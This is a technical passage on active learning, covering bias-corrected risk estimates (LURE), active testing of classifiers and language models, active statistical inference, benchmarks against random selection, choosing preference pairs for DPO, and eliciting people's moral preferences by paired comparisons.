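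$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

Here $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability of drawing the message if all the remaining messages were equally likely. The weights now average 1 at every position. If the learner draws evenly, or labels the whole pool, every weight is exactly 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE varies no more than PURE under a mild condition on how the learner draws, and they recommend LURE in every case.

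Now let the learner draw two messages from the same pool in proportion to their losses. It draws the 4 first, with probability 4/8, and then the 2, with probability 2/4. The plain average is 3, which is too high. The weights are

$$v_1 = 1 + \left(\frac{1/4}{1/2} - 1\right)\frac{2}{3} = \frac23, \qquad v_2 = 1 + \left(\frac{1/3}{1/2} - 1\right)\frac{2}{2} = \frac23,$$

and the corrected estimate is (2/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2)/2 = 2, which is exactly right.

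The estimate would have been right for any other pair too. If the learner draws a 1 and then the 4, the weights are 5/3 and 7/12, and the estimate is again 2. Farquhar and colleagues prove that drawing in proportion to the true losses always gives the exact answer, whereas the average of two draws made with equal probability from this pool can range from 1 to 3. Nobody can draw this way in practice, because it requires knowing the losses that the learner is trying to find out. But the result shows that well-chosen probabilities can reduce the variance of an estimate as well as remove its bias.

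Badly chosen probabilities make the estimate more variable. Suppose the learner wrongly predicts a low loss for the message whose loss is 4, and so gives it a 5 per cent chance of being drawn first. In the rare runs where it is drawn first, that one answer adds 7.3 to the estimate, although the true value is 2.

### Randomising a top-score rule

Most query loops take the message with the highest score, so its probability is 1 and every other message's is 0. No weight can then correct for the messages that had no chance of being chosen. If the learner takes the 4 and then the 2 with certainty, the LURE weights are 1/2 and 1/3, and the estimate is 1.33 every time. Before using the weights, the designer has to turn the scores into probabilities that give every remaining message a chance of being chosen.

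Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to choose messages. A softmax rule draws each message with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. An epsilon-greedy rule usually takes the top-scoring message, but with some small probability it picks one uniformly at random instead.

Both methods meet the formal requirement, but epsilon-greedy wastes most of the answers. With 10,000 messages and fifty queries, a tenth of them random, the five random answers get weights of about 10, and the 45 top-scoring answers get weights of 0.005 or less. A common measure of how much information a weighted sample carries is its effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 5, so the correction in effect discards the 45 top-scoring answers. Drawing in proportion to the score, mixed with some uniform draws, spreads the weights more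 evenly. With either method, the program must save each probability when it makes the draw, because the scores change after every answer.

### When weighting helps training

An unbiased estimate of the risk should lead to a better model, and it does when the model is simple. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, choosing the points by a method that favoured unusual ones. Those points pulled the unweighted line away from the best fit. Weighting them brought the line close to the one fitted to the whole pool and lowered its error on new data.

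They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 weights on images of handwritten digits. The correction removed the bias from the estimated risk, and the estimate's variance was similar or lower. Yet the network trained with the correction had slightly worse loss and accuracy on test images than the one trained without it. Repeating the experiment with clothing images, balanced classes and a network that used dropout gave similar or slightly worse results.

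Farquhar and colleagues argue that overfitting makes the training loss understate the risk, while choosing hard examples makes it overstate the risk. For the straight line, overfitting was small and the sampling bias dominated, so removing it helped. For the network on digits, the two biases were of similar size, and removing the sampling bias left nothing to offset the overfitting. On the clothing images, overfitting was larger than the sampling bias, so the correction could do little. This may be why active learning for neural networks has often succeeded without correcting the sampling bias. Of fifteen well-cited active learning papers they checked, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

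*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation. A depth uncertainty network treats its number of layers as unknown and initially gives more weight to shallow, simple versions of itself, so it should overfit less when labels are few. If cancellation were the full explanation, the correction should help such a network. On nine regression datasets, with forty runs each, the networks did overfit less than networks with dropout, but the correction made no difference to their performance on test data.

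Murray and colleagues argue that sampling bias and overfitting bias do not cancel. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and overfitting contributes variance, which can only add to the error. In their view, weighting reduces bias but increases variance by about as much, except in models simple enough to be determined by a few points. Their experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest. They meant to study networks whose sampling bias exceeds their overfitting bias, but they report the reverse for the datasets they show and then proceed as if the condition held.

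A simpler reason applies to any model that can fit all its answers. If the loss on every labelled example is zero, multiplying the losses by weights changes nothing. A filter with a single cut-off has to accept more errors on scams to make fewer on newsletters, or the reverse, and the weights determine which it does. A filter flexible enough to get all four groups of mail right does not have to make that choice.

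For training, then, the case for correction depends on the following conditions.

| Condition | Correct? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too simple to fit all the answers | Yes | The weights decide which mistakes it accepts |
| The queries heavily over-represent a rare kind of input | Usually | Without weights, that kind dominates the fit |
| The learner drew inputs roughly in proportion to their losses | Usually | Weighting then reduces variance as well as bias |
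| The model is a flexible network with few labels | Usually not | The correction had no effect or did slight harm |
| A few answers carry most of the weight | No | The fit depends on those few answers |
| Future inputs will differ from the pool | Little point | The change of population matters more |
| Some inputs had no chance of a query | Only in part | Nothing in the sample stands for them |

The evidence on neural networks comes from small ones. The work on large language models discussed below uses the weights for testing, so it doesn't show how they affect training. A designer who is unsure can fit the model with and without the weights and compare the two versions on randomly chosen answers.

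### Testing a finished model

These doubts do not apply when the model is already trained and the designer only wants to measure its error. No further training takes place, so there is no overfitting for the sampling bias to offset. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses LURE for this purpose, drawing test inputs in proportion to their expected loss.

Kossen and colleagues estimate that loss using a second model, the surrogate, which predicts the true label. If the filter classifies a message as legitimate and the surrogate gives it a 30 per cent chance of being spam, the expected loss is 0.3. Noise matters here, unlike in training, because the filter will get many randomly labelled messages wrong, and these mistakes count towards its error. BALD would avoid such messages, and in one of the experiments a BALD-style score did worse than plain entropy.

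The surrogate should differ from the model under test, because a surrogate that makes the same predictions cannot reveal the model's mistakes. For a standard image network trained on only 250 clothing images, choosing test inputs by the network's own entropy was worse than choosing them at random. A random forest was the best surrogate for that network, even though it needs much less compute. On larger tasks, groups of networks worked well because they identified more of the original network's confident mistakes, which contribute most to the loss. A group of five small networks worked better than a single larger one.

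With such surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on two image collections, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Kossen and colleagues based this comparison on the median squared error over many runs, which is not sensitive to an occasional very bad run.

Those runs are a real concern if the surrogate is uncertain. The filter from earlier gets 1 per cent of 9,000 plain messages and 30 per cent of 1,000 borderline ones wrong, for a risk of 3.9 per cent. Suppose the surrogate estimates these two rates correctly but cannot identify the individual mistakes. Drawing in proportion to expected loss then sends 77 per cent of the queries to the borderline group and gives each mistake on a plain message a weight of 3.9, and the variance is the same as for random testing. Drawing in proportion to the square root of the error rate instead sends 38 per cent of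 the queries to the borderline group and cuts the variance nearly in half. With 200 labels, the standard error falls from 1.4 percentage points to 1.0.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the general form of this rule, which is the square root of the expected squared loss. They also add a correction based on cheap predictions. Suppose another model labels the whole pool. The designer can then compute a rough loss $\tilde L_i$ for every message, and the exact average $\tilde R$ of these rough losses. If the drawn messages have higher rough losses than the pool, the estimate is probably too high, so the method subtracts part of the excess:

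$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\big(L_m - \lambda(\tilde L_m - \tilde R)\big).$$

The adjustment averages zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the cheap labels are poor. The best $\lambda$ reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the original estimate and the adjustment. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by 64 per cent. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 is a cautious choice, since it usually reduces the variance if the correlation is above about 0.25.

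Across 1,000 trials on each of six tasks, with up to 500 labels, this method nearly always had a lower median squared error than random testing or plain LURE. Plain LURE did worse than random testing on both image tasks, one of them CIFAR-100, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. Kossen and colleagues had halved the number of labels needed on CIFAR-100 with a different surrogate, so the result depends heavily on the choice of surrogate.

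### Testing language models

Retraining a surrogate after every answer is impractical for a large language model, so *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* gives the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updates it. Across four text-classification tasks, four versions of the model under test and budgets of up to 400 labels, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32 per cent compared with random testing. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels.

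The surrogate can be much smaller than the model being tested. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for selecting test questions for a model ten times its size, and so did a 4-billion-parameter model from a different family. The method can also select questions by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, and then the large model has to answer only those questions. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing still usually beat random testing, but the gain disappeared in the most difficult setting.

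Reweighting failed clearly in one case, in which a 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose film-review sentences for testing a model of the same size. Of the 45 sentences on which the tested model had the highest losses, 75 per cent had the wrong label. The surrogate was probably confident about these sentences too, so it gave them a low chance of selection, and any that were selected had both a huge loss and a large weight. Removing the sentences with high losses fixed the problem. The smaller surrogate had worked in the same setting without this step. When one answer dominates an estimate, the designer should check its label before trusting the estimate.

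A designer normally runs such a test once and needs to know how far off the result might be. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* estimates this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Its nominal 95 per cent intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88 per cent of the time overall, and about 94 per cent of the time in most runs after the first hundred labels. Resampling treats the draws as independent, although each depends on earlier ones. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive an interval for the risk itself that accounts for this dependence. It also applies to plain LURE, which is the case where $\lambda$ is zero. The interval is valid only for large samples, and only if every input keeps some minimum chance of selection.

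### Measuring a population

Sometimes the designer wants a fact about the population and has no interest in the model, such as what share of the mail is spam or what share of voters approve of a politician. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's predictions for everyone and pay for labels only to correct them. With $n$ inputs, a prediction $f(x_i)$ for each, and a probability $\pi_i$ of asking about input $i$, their estimate of the average label is

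$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) + \frac{a_i}{\pi_i}\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\right),$$

where $a_i$ is again 1 if they asked and 0 if not. On average, the second part exactly cancels the errors in the first, so a bad model makes the estimate noisier but not biased. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\pi(x)}{\pi(x)}\,\big(y-f(x)\big)^2\right].$$

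The best probabilities are again proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.

Suppose half of the 10,000 messages are spam, the filter has the same error rates as before, and the owner will label about 500.

| Method | Standard error | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels only | 2.2 points | About 4,000 |
| Random labels and the filter's predictions | 1.0 point | About 930 |
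| Chosen labels and the filter's predictions | 0.8 points | 500 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the predictions, and choosing which labels to collect then cuts the number still needed by nearly half. Zrnic and Candès report savings of over 80 per cent compared with random labels alone, in experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins. The saving in this example is 87 per cent, but a designer who already uses the predictions should expect a smaller gain from choosing the labels.

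For two-label tasks, Zrnic and Candès's practical rule selects questions in proportion to the model's chance of error instead of its square root. Used alone, this rule would do no better than random choice in the example. They mix it with uniform random draws, because a model that is confident but wrong would otherwise produce very large weights. A half-and-half mixture, their default when the model learns as it goes, brings the standard error to within one per cent of the best possible. If past data are available, the designer can use them to tune the mixture instead. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adds another safeguard to the sampling rule.

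The method also gives confidence intervals that are valid for any model when samples are large. For the inbox, 500 chosen labels give a 95 per cent interval of about 1.6 points either side of the estimate. The same approach works for medians and regression coefficients, although the best questions depend on the target. For a regression coefficient, the best questions are those where the model is likely to be wrong and the input strongly influences that coefficient.

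## Checking the result against questions picked at random

A corrected estimate shows the inbox owner how often the filter is wrong, but not whether fifty random messages would have produced an equally good filter. To find out, the designer must compare two filters that differ only in how the learner picked its messages. Several common shortcuts in this comparison make active learning look better than it is.

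### What a fair comparison includes

Both filters need the same kind of model and the same number of answers. Some studies leave out the random filter and compare training on the chosen labels with training on the whole pool, which can make any method look good. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, review 164 studies of recognising animals in sound recordings and camera-trap pictures. They point out that camera traps produce many near-identical frames, so a small random share of them may be enough to train a good classifier. A reported saving of over 99 per cent can therefore come as much from the redundant pool as from the query rule.

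One random run is not enough, because it may be unlucky. McEwen and colleagues found that the reported performance of random selection varies by as much as 13 per cent between studies that use the same data and settings. Active learning and random selection therefore both need several runs from different starting samples.

The test messages should be a random sample that neither filter trained on. The messages left in the pool after active learning are not a suitable test set. The filter in the earlier example gets 1 per cent of 9,000 plain messages and 30 per cent of 1,000 borderline ones wrong, for a risk of 3.9 per cent. If the learner has queried 500 of the borderline messages, the filter's error on the remaining 9,500 messages is only 2.5 per cent, because half of the borderline ones have been removed. If the learner had chosen its queries at random, the error on the remaining messages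 would still be about 3.9 per cent.

The total number of labels should also include those used for testing. Suppose active learning needs 100 training labels, random selection needs 300, and either filter needs 300 more for testing. Active learning then needs 400 labels in total instead of 600, a saving of one third, compared with two thirds if only training labels are counted. McEwen and colleagues found few if any studies that counted test labels.

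Tuning is harder to account for. Researchers who work with fully labelled data can try eight query rules and report the best, but the owner of an unlabelled inbox would have to label more messages to try each one. Even if all eight rules are only as good as random selection, and chance moves each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best will look 1.4 points better on average. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, found that some rule usually beat random selection on a given dataset, but it was not always the same rule.

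A comparison at a single budget lets the researcher pick the budget where the lead is widest. One rule may improve quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly but ends up more accurate. Plotting the error of both filters after every batch shows this, and averaging each filter's error over the whole curve gives a single figure if one is needed.

If two filters disagree on 10 per cent of the mail and one is two percentage points more accurate, it takes about 1,000 randomly chosen, labelled messages to make that difference twice its standard error. Few designers can label that many to test one filter, so most have to rely on published benchmarks.

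### What the benchmarks found

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons for *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025). They combined 92 datasets, 28 programs for choosing queries, six batch sizes, three kinds of classifier, and 100 different pairings of split and opening sample per dataset. The resulting 4,636,800 combinations took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

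Over the whole grid, only the margin rules ranked above random selection. On most datasets the rules differed by less than 1 per cent, and no rule did well on all of them. Two programs for the same method sometimes gave quite different results. For QUIRE, a method that selects informative and typical examples, the correlation between the two programs' results was only 0.45.

The ranking somewhat understates how well active learning performs, because Gonsior and colleagues counted missing results as zero. This penalises programs that crashed or took more than five minutes per round, which random selection rarely does because it is so simple. Most rules also ended up choosing largely the same examples, probably because many runs labelled much of a small dataset, which leaves little room for rules to differ. A designer who can label only a small share of a large pool might therefore see bigger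 differences, in either direction.

The grid also helps explain why earlier surveys contradict one another. Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of their combinations and ranked the rules on each. With fewer than 2,000 combinations, the ranking was often very different from the full one. With about 4,000 or more, its correlation with the full ranking was nearly always above 0.8. A new rule tested on a few datasets with one batch size can easily come out best by chance.

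In the seven biodiversity studies that reported a saving and had a random baseline, active learning cut the number of labels by 64 per cent on average, and by 89 per cent in the best case. Seven studies are a small sample, though, and researchers who find a saving may be more likely to report one. Moller and colleagues, who reported the 89 per cent saving, also found that uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection over much of the learning curve. Kholghi and colleagues tried seven rules on long environmental recordings. Margin sampling, which did best in Gonsior's grid, was the only one that never beat random selection. The largest gains came from rules that combined informativeness with diversity.

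*A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (Nair and Foppa, 2026) reports similarly mixed results. Models that predict an electronic property were about as accurate when trained on 10 per cent of one large database as when trained on all of it. In another case, Zhang and colleagues chose crystal structures by how much variety each added, and models trained on these predicted better than models trained on structures picked at random.

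A benchmark can also fail to show a real gain. Nair and Foppa describe how Boley and colleagues searched perovskites, a family of crystals, for ones that strongly resist compression. In a benchmark on materials with known properties, the query rules only matched random selection. In the real search, which used simulations to compute the properties of new materials, one combination of model and query rule clearly beat the rest. The benchmark data contained too few exceptional materials to show the difference. Nair and Foppa add that chemists do not pick experiments at random, so an expert's choices would often be a fairer baseline.

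### When one model's sample trains another

Labelled data often outlast the model used to choose them. The inbox owner may replace the word-counting filter next year and want to train the new filter on the old labels.

Lowell and colleagues compared samples chosen by uncertainty with random samples on four text-classification tasks, with three models, a support vector machine and two neural networks. Each model chose samples of 10 and 20 per cent of the pool, and all three models then trained on each sample. A model trained on its own queries beat the same model trained on a random sample in 17 of 24 comparisons, with differences ranging from −1.9 to +1.8 percentage points. A model trained on another model's queries beat random sampling in only 20 of 48.

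The samples transferred better in a second kind of task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. There, chosen samples did at least as well as random ones in all 16 comparisons, even when a different model had chosen them. The gains were mostly between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, explain why no method can guarantee reuse. They call the model that chooses the sample the selector and the model that later trains on it the consumer. A sample is reusable if the consumer does better with it, on average, than with a random sample of the same size. Any active learner has to take fewer examples than a random sample would from some part of the population, and there is always some possible consumer that needs exactly those examples.

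One demonstration has four groups along a line, with alternating labels. The two middle groups are large, and the two outer ones each hold 1 per cent of the data. The selector, the model that picks examples for labelling, can draw only one boundary. It puts the boundary between the large groups and mostly picks examples near it. It would get the outer groups wrong whichever examples it picked. A more flexible model trained on the same labels (the consumer) could get them right, but it has hardly any examples from those groups to learn from. With small samples, it did worse than when it was trained on examples picked at random.

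Importance weights can correct the proportions of such a sample, but they can't supply information about a group the sample missed. Suppose a random sample of 400 labels contains four members of an outer group on average, and the selector picks members of that group at a tenth of that rate. About two thirds of the selector's samples of the same size will contain no members of the group, so there will be nothing to weight. Less than 2 per cent of random samples would miss the group.

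On four existing datasets, van Tulder and Loog used a linear selector to choose samples with known probabilities, then trained six kinds of consumer on those samples. Some consumers did better than with randomly chosen samples, and some did worse. In quite a few cases, dropping the weights improved the result, probably because a few heavily weighted examples had too much influence. A designer who expects to change models should therefore choose a larger share of the examples to label at random and, as McEwen and colleagues advise, store a record of how the learner chose the rest.

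### Random pairs for training language models

Developers fine-tune language models on preferences. A judge, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these choices without first fitting a separate model of what the judge likes. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

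$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how close the model should stay to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In online DPO, the current model writes the answers, the judge compares some of them, the model trains on those comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

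*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to choose which pairs the judge sees. The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then takes the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. An answer's implied reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions, with three runs of each method. All the judges were models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

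The active rule had no consistent advantage. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge. With judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study, random pairs did better in all six comparisons, once by 85 per cent to 66. Each cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 with random pairs. The lack of a gain is the stronger objection, because three extra minutes of computing might matter little compared with an expert's time.

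The win rate can be misleading because the same judge labelled the pairs and scored the results. In one run, the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all sixteen sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate had risen above 70 per cent. For this reason, Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard tests.

The active rule did have one advantage on those tests. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with the two weaker judges, its accuracy fell by 10 and 12 percentage points on average with random pairs, but barely fell with the active rule. The random runs varied so widely that one or two collapses out of three probably account for these averages. On the instruction-following task, accuracy fell by more than 9 points on average in three of nine settings with the active rule, and in three of nine with random pairs. With three runs per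 setting, this is weak evidence that choosing pairs prevents collapse.

### Where choosing pairs has helped

Researchers have had doubts about choosing preference queries for as long as they have used the method. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, the agent performed worse with this rule than without it. They called the rule a crude approximation to the uncertainty in the learned reward, and said they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

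Later work on simulated robots found gains under particular conditions. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing queries by committee disagreement scored 41.6 on one running task, against 34.2 for random queries, when the learner started with 50 answers. The gain was smaller with 25 answers, which were probably too few to train the committee, and with 100, which were enough to learn the reward without choosing queries. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain pairs brought a modest gain, but how much behaviour each query showed mattered more.

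In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models, and a committee of reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a language model judged them. The table shows how much the resulting pairs improved a model trained with DPO, measured by its average score on four tests, and a separately trained reward model, measured on a different test.

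| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Widest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large model's answer over a small one's | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

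With DPO, the uncertainty rule did worse than random selection, while selecting for a wide gap did much better. The wide-gap rules with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat random selection with 60,000. The last row suggests that most of this gain comes from the gap itself, because a fixed rule that needs no judge did slightly better. But that rule did badly for training reward models and with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the selection rules beforehand, which would use up some of the labels of a designer who had only 10,000 in total.

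Oh and colleagues' rule also selected for wide gaps, so the difference is probably due to the pool. Thirty models of very different ability produce both good and bad answers to the same prompt, whereas one model's answers tend to be similar in quality. The rules also measured the gap differently. At the start of online DPO, the model and its fixed copy are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the rule can't produce a ranking.

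*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite kind of pair, arguing that near-ties are the most informative because they are the most ambiguous. This makes sense for measuring a reward precisely, since a judgement that could go either way carries the most information about the size of a small gap. Training on near-ties is riskier. If the judge prefers the better answer only 55 per cent of the time, 45 labels in every 100 push the model towards the worse one, compared with 5 in 100 when the judge is right 95 per cent of the time. Even for reward models, Melikidze and colleagues found that rules which often compared two strong answers did worse than picking pairs at random.

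Before choosing a rule, a designer can check the pool by having all the candidate answers to a few dozen random prompts judged. If the answers to a prompt differ widely in quality, selecting for a wide gap is worth trying, with both random pairs and a fixed large-against-small rule as baselines. If the answers are similar in quality, random pairs are the better default. Wide gaps are a poor choice when the aim is to learn where people hesitate or disagree, as it often is with moral questions, because nearly everyone picks the same answer in a wide-gap pair.

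## Asking people about their preferences and moral judgements

A paired comparison asks a person which of two options is better. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) note in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* that people struggle to put a number on what an outcome is worth to them but can usually say which of two they prefer. Researchers have used such comparisons to study who should receive a donated kidney and whom a self-driving car should spare. A learner can estimate how much weight a person gives each feature of the options if it has enough answers.

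### From choices to weights

The usual model is linear. It describes an option by a list of features $x$, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the results to get a score, $u(x) = w \cdot x$. The person prefers the option with the higher score. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) points out that this model doesn't assume the person is a utilitarian, because the features can include things like a patient's past crimes.

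People sometimes pick the option with the lower score, so the learner also needs a rule for how often this happens. The most common is the Bradley–Terry rule:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_A - x_B)}}.$$

The person picks A half the time if the scores are equal, 73 per cent of the time if A leads by 1 point, and 95 per cent of the time if it leads by 3 points.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the two kidney patients below. The weights are invented and represent a person who ignores the last two features.

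| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 40 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Body weight | Underweight | Obese | | 0 | 0 |

Patient A scores 0.2 points higher, so this person would choose A 55 per cent of the time. Participants in the study chose A in 52.9 per cent of their answers. Doubling all the weights would raise this person's rate of choosing A to 60 per cent without changing which patient they favour, so the overall size of the weights measures how consistent a person is.

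If a person never wavered, choosing A would rule out every set of weights in which ten years of life count for more than one dependant plus two years of waiting. Each new pair would narrow the remaining possibilities in the same way. When a person does waver, an answer only changes how probable each set of weights is. Suppose the learner thinks a year of life is equally likely to have a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The chance of choosing A is 55 per cent if the weight is 0.1 and 31 per cent if it is 0.2, so an answer of A raises the probability that the weight is 0.1 from one half to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.31), or 0.64.

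### Why useful questions are hard

A learner could find how much weight a person gives to a year of life by varying how many more years B would gain than A and finding where the person's choice switches. For this person, the switch comes at 12 extra years. A binary search between 0 and 40 would try 20, 10, 15 and then 12.5. The person gives their usual answer 69 per cent of the time at 20 extra years, but only 51 per cent at 12.5. The search therefore moves towards the questions the person answers least consistently.

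In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second could be the right one, asking someone to compare 4.9 with 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. They trace the problem to a popular rule called volume removal, which picks the pair whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses. The rule scores a pair only by how evenly the predicted answers are divided. Two identical options divide them perfectly, so they get the highest score even though the answer carries no information.

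Their remedy is to choose the pair expected to give the most information about the weights. This is the BALD score with the person's own uncertainty as the noise. Suppose an option loses 1 point for each metre per second it is from the preferred speed. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 yields about 0.007 bits, because even someone who wants the robot to move fast would choose 5.1 only 55 per cent of the time. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 also splits the range in half, but yields about 0.74 bits.

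Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-based questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from them. The human study did not include random questions, but in computer simulations the information rule led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard choice for preference learning.

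The remedy helps most with early questions. Once the robot knows that the preferred speed lies between 4.5 and 5.5, the best remaining pair yields only about 0.06 bits of information, and the person would give their usual answer at most 73 per cent of the time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a rule that stops the learner when the best available question would take more time and effort than its information is worth.

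### Three assumptions

Keswani and colleagues list three assumptions behind active learning of preferences: that preferences stay the same over time and do not depend on the order of the questions, that the hypothesis class suits the way the person decides, and that answers contain only limited noise.

These assumptions are harder to defend for moral choices than for films or laptop bags, where they may be reasonable. Many people have never had to make the moral choices they are asked about, and mistakes in them harm someone other than the person answering.

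### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues tested the first and third assumptions by asking people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten daily sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding anyone who answered fewer than half the questions.

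When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people chose the same patient at least 99 per cent of the time. They were less consistent about the controversial pairs. The paper's summary gives 10 to 18 per cent as the share of answers that changed, while its detailed results give 10 to 14 per cent for the four most divisive pairs. Both ranges count answers that differ from the person's more frequent choice, so they understate how often two answers conflict. For one pair with 14 per cent instability, the averages imply that two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time.

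In the second study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so haste does not explain the changes. A better predictor was how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own fitted weights, as the Bradley–Terry rule would suggest. An active learner looks for these close pairs. An answer that matches the person's usual choice 86 per cent of the time can give at most 0.42 bits about that choice, compared with 0.92 bits at 99 per cent.

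The fitted models also shifted between sessions. In the second study, models fitted to two sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers per session, so the researchers also fitted models to an artificial chooser that always followed one rule, and those agreed on 88.6 per cent of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent, only about six percentage points less than models of the same person.

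*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the main finding. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and found that 6 to 20 per cent of answers to repeated pairs changed. Answers changed more often for pairs with more trade-offs. Models fitted to individuals made errors 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable.

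In both studies, most pairs were random, so neither shows what happens when a learner chooses the questions.

### Simulated people who break the assumptions

Keswani and colleagues studied that question in their 2024 simulations. Each simulated person had random weights on 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. The researchers fitted a linear model to the answers and tested it on 1,000 new pairs, averaging over 50 simulated people per setting. They compared random questions with two active rules. One selected the pair nearest the model's current boundary, and the other, the Bayesian rule, used BALD.

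| Simulated person | Bayesian questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Fixed linear preferences, no noise | Better |
| Noise added to the difference in scores | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights that vary from question to question | About the same at almost every noise level |
| Preferences that change once, five features | Often better, after a period of recovery |
| A late or drastic change, ten features | Often the same or worse |
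| A decision tree, few features | Often the same or worse |
| A decision tree, many features | Slightly better after 30 questions |
| A few interactions between features | Better after 30 questions |
| Features that the learner cannot see | A smaller lead the more features are missing |

The boundary rule was usually less robust. It recovered more slowly when preferences changed, and its advantage disappeared when there was a lot of noise.

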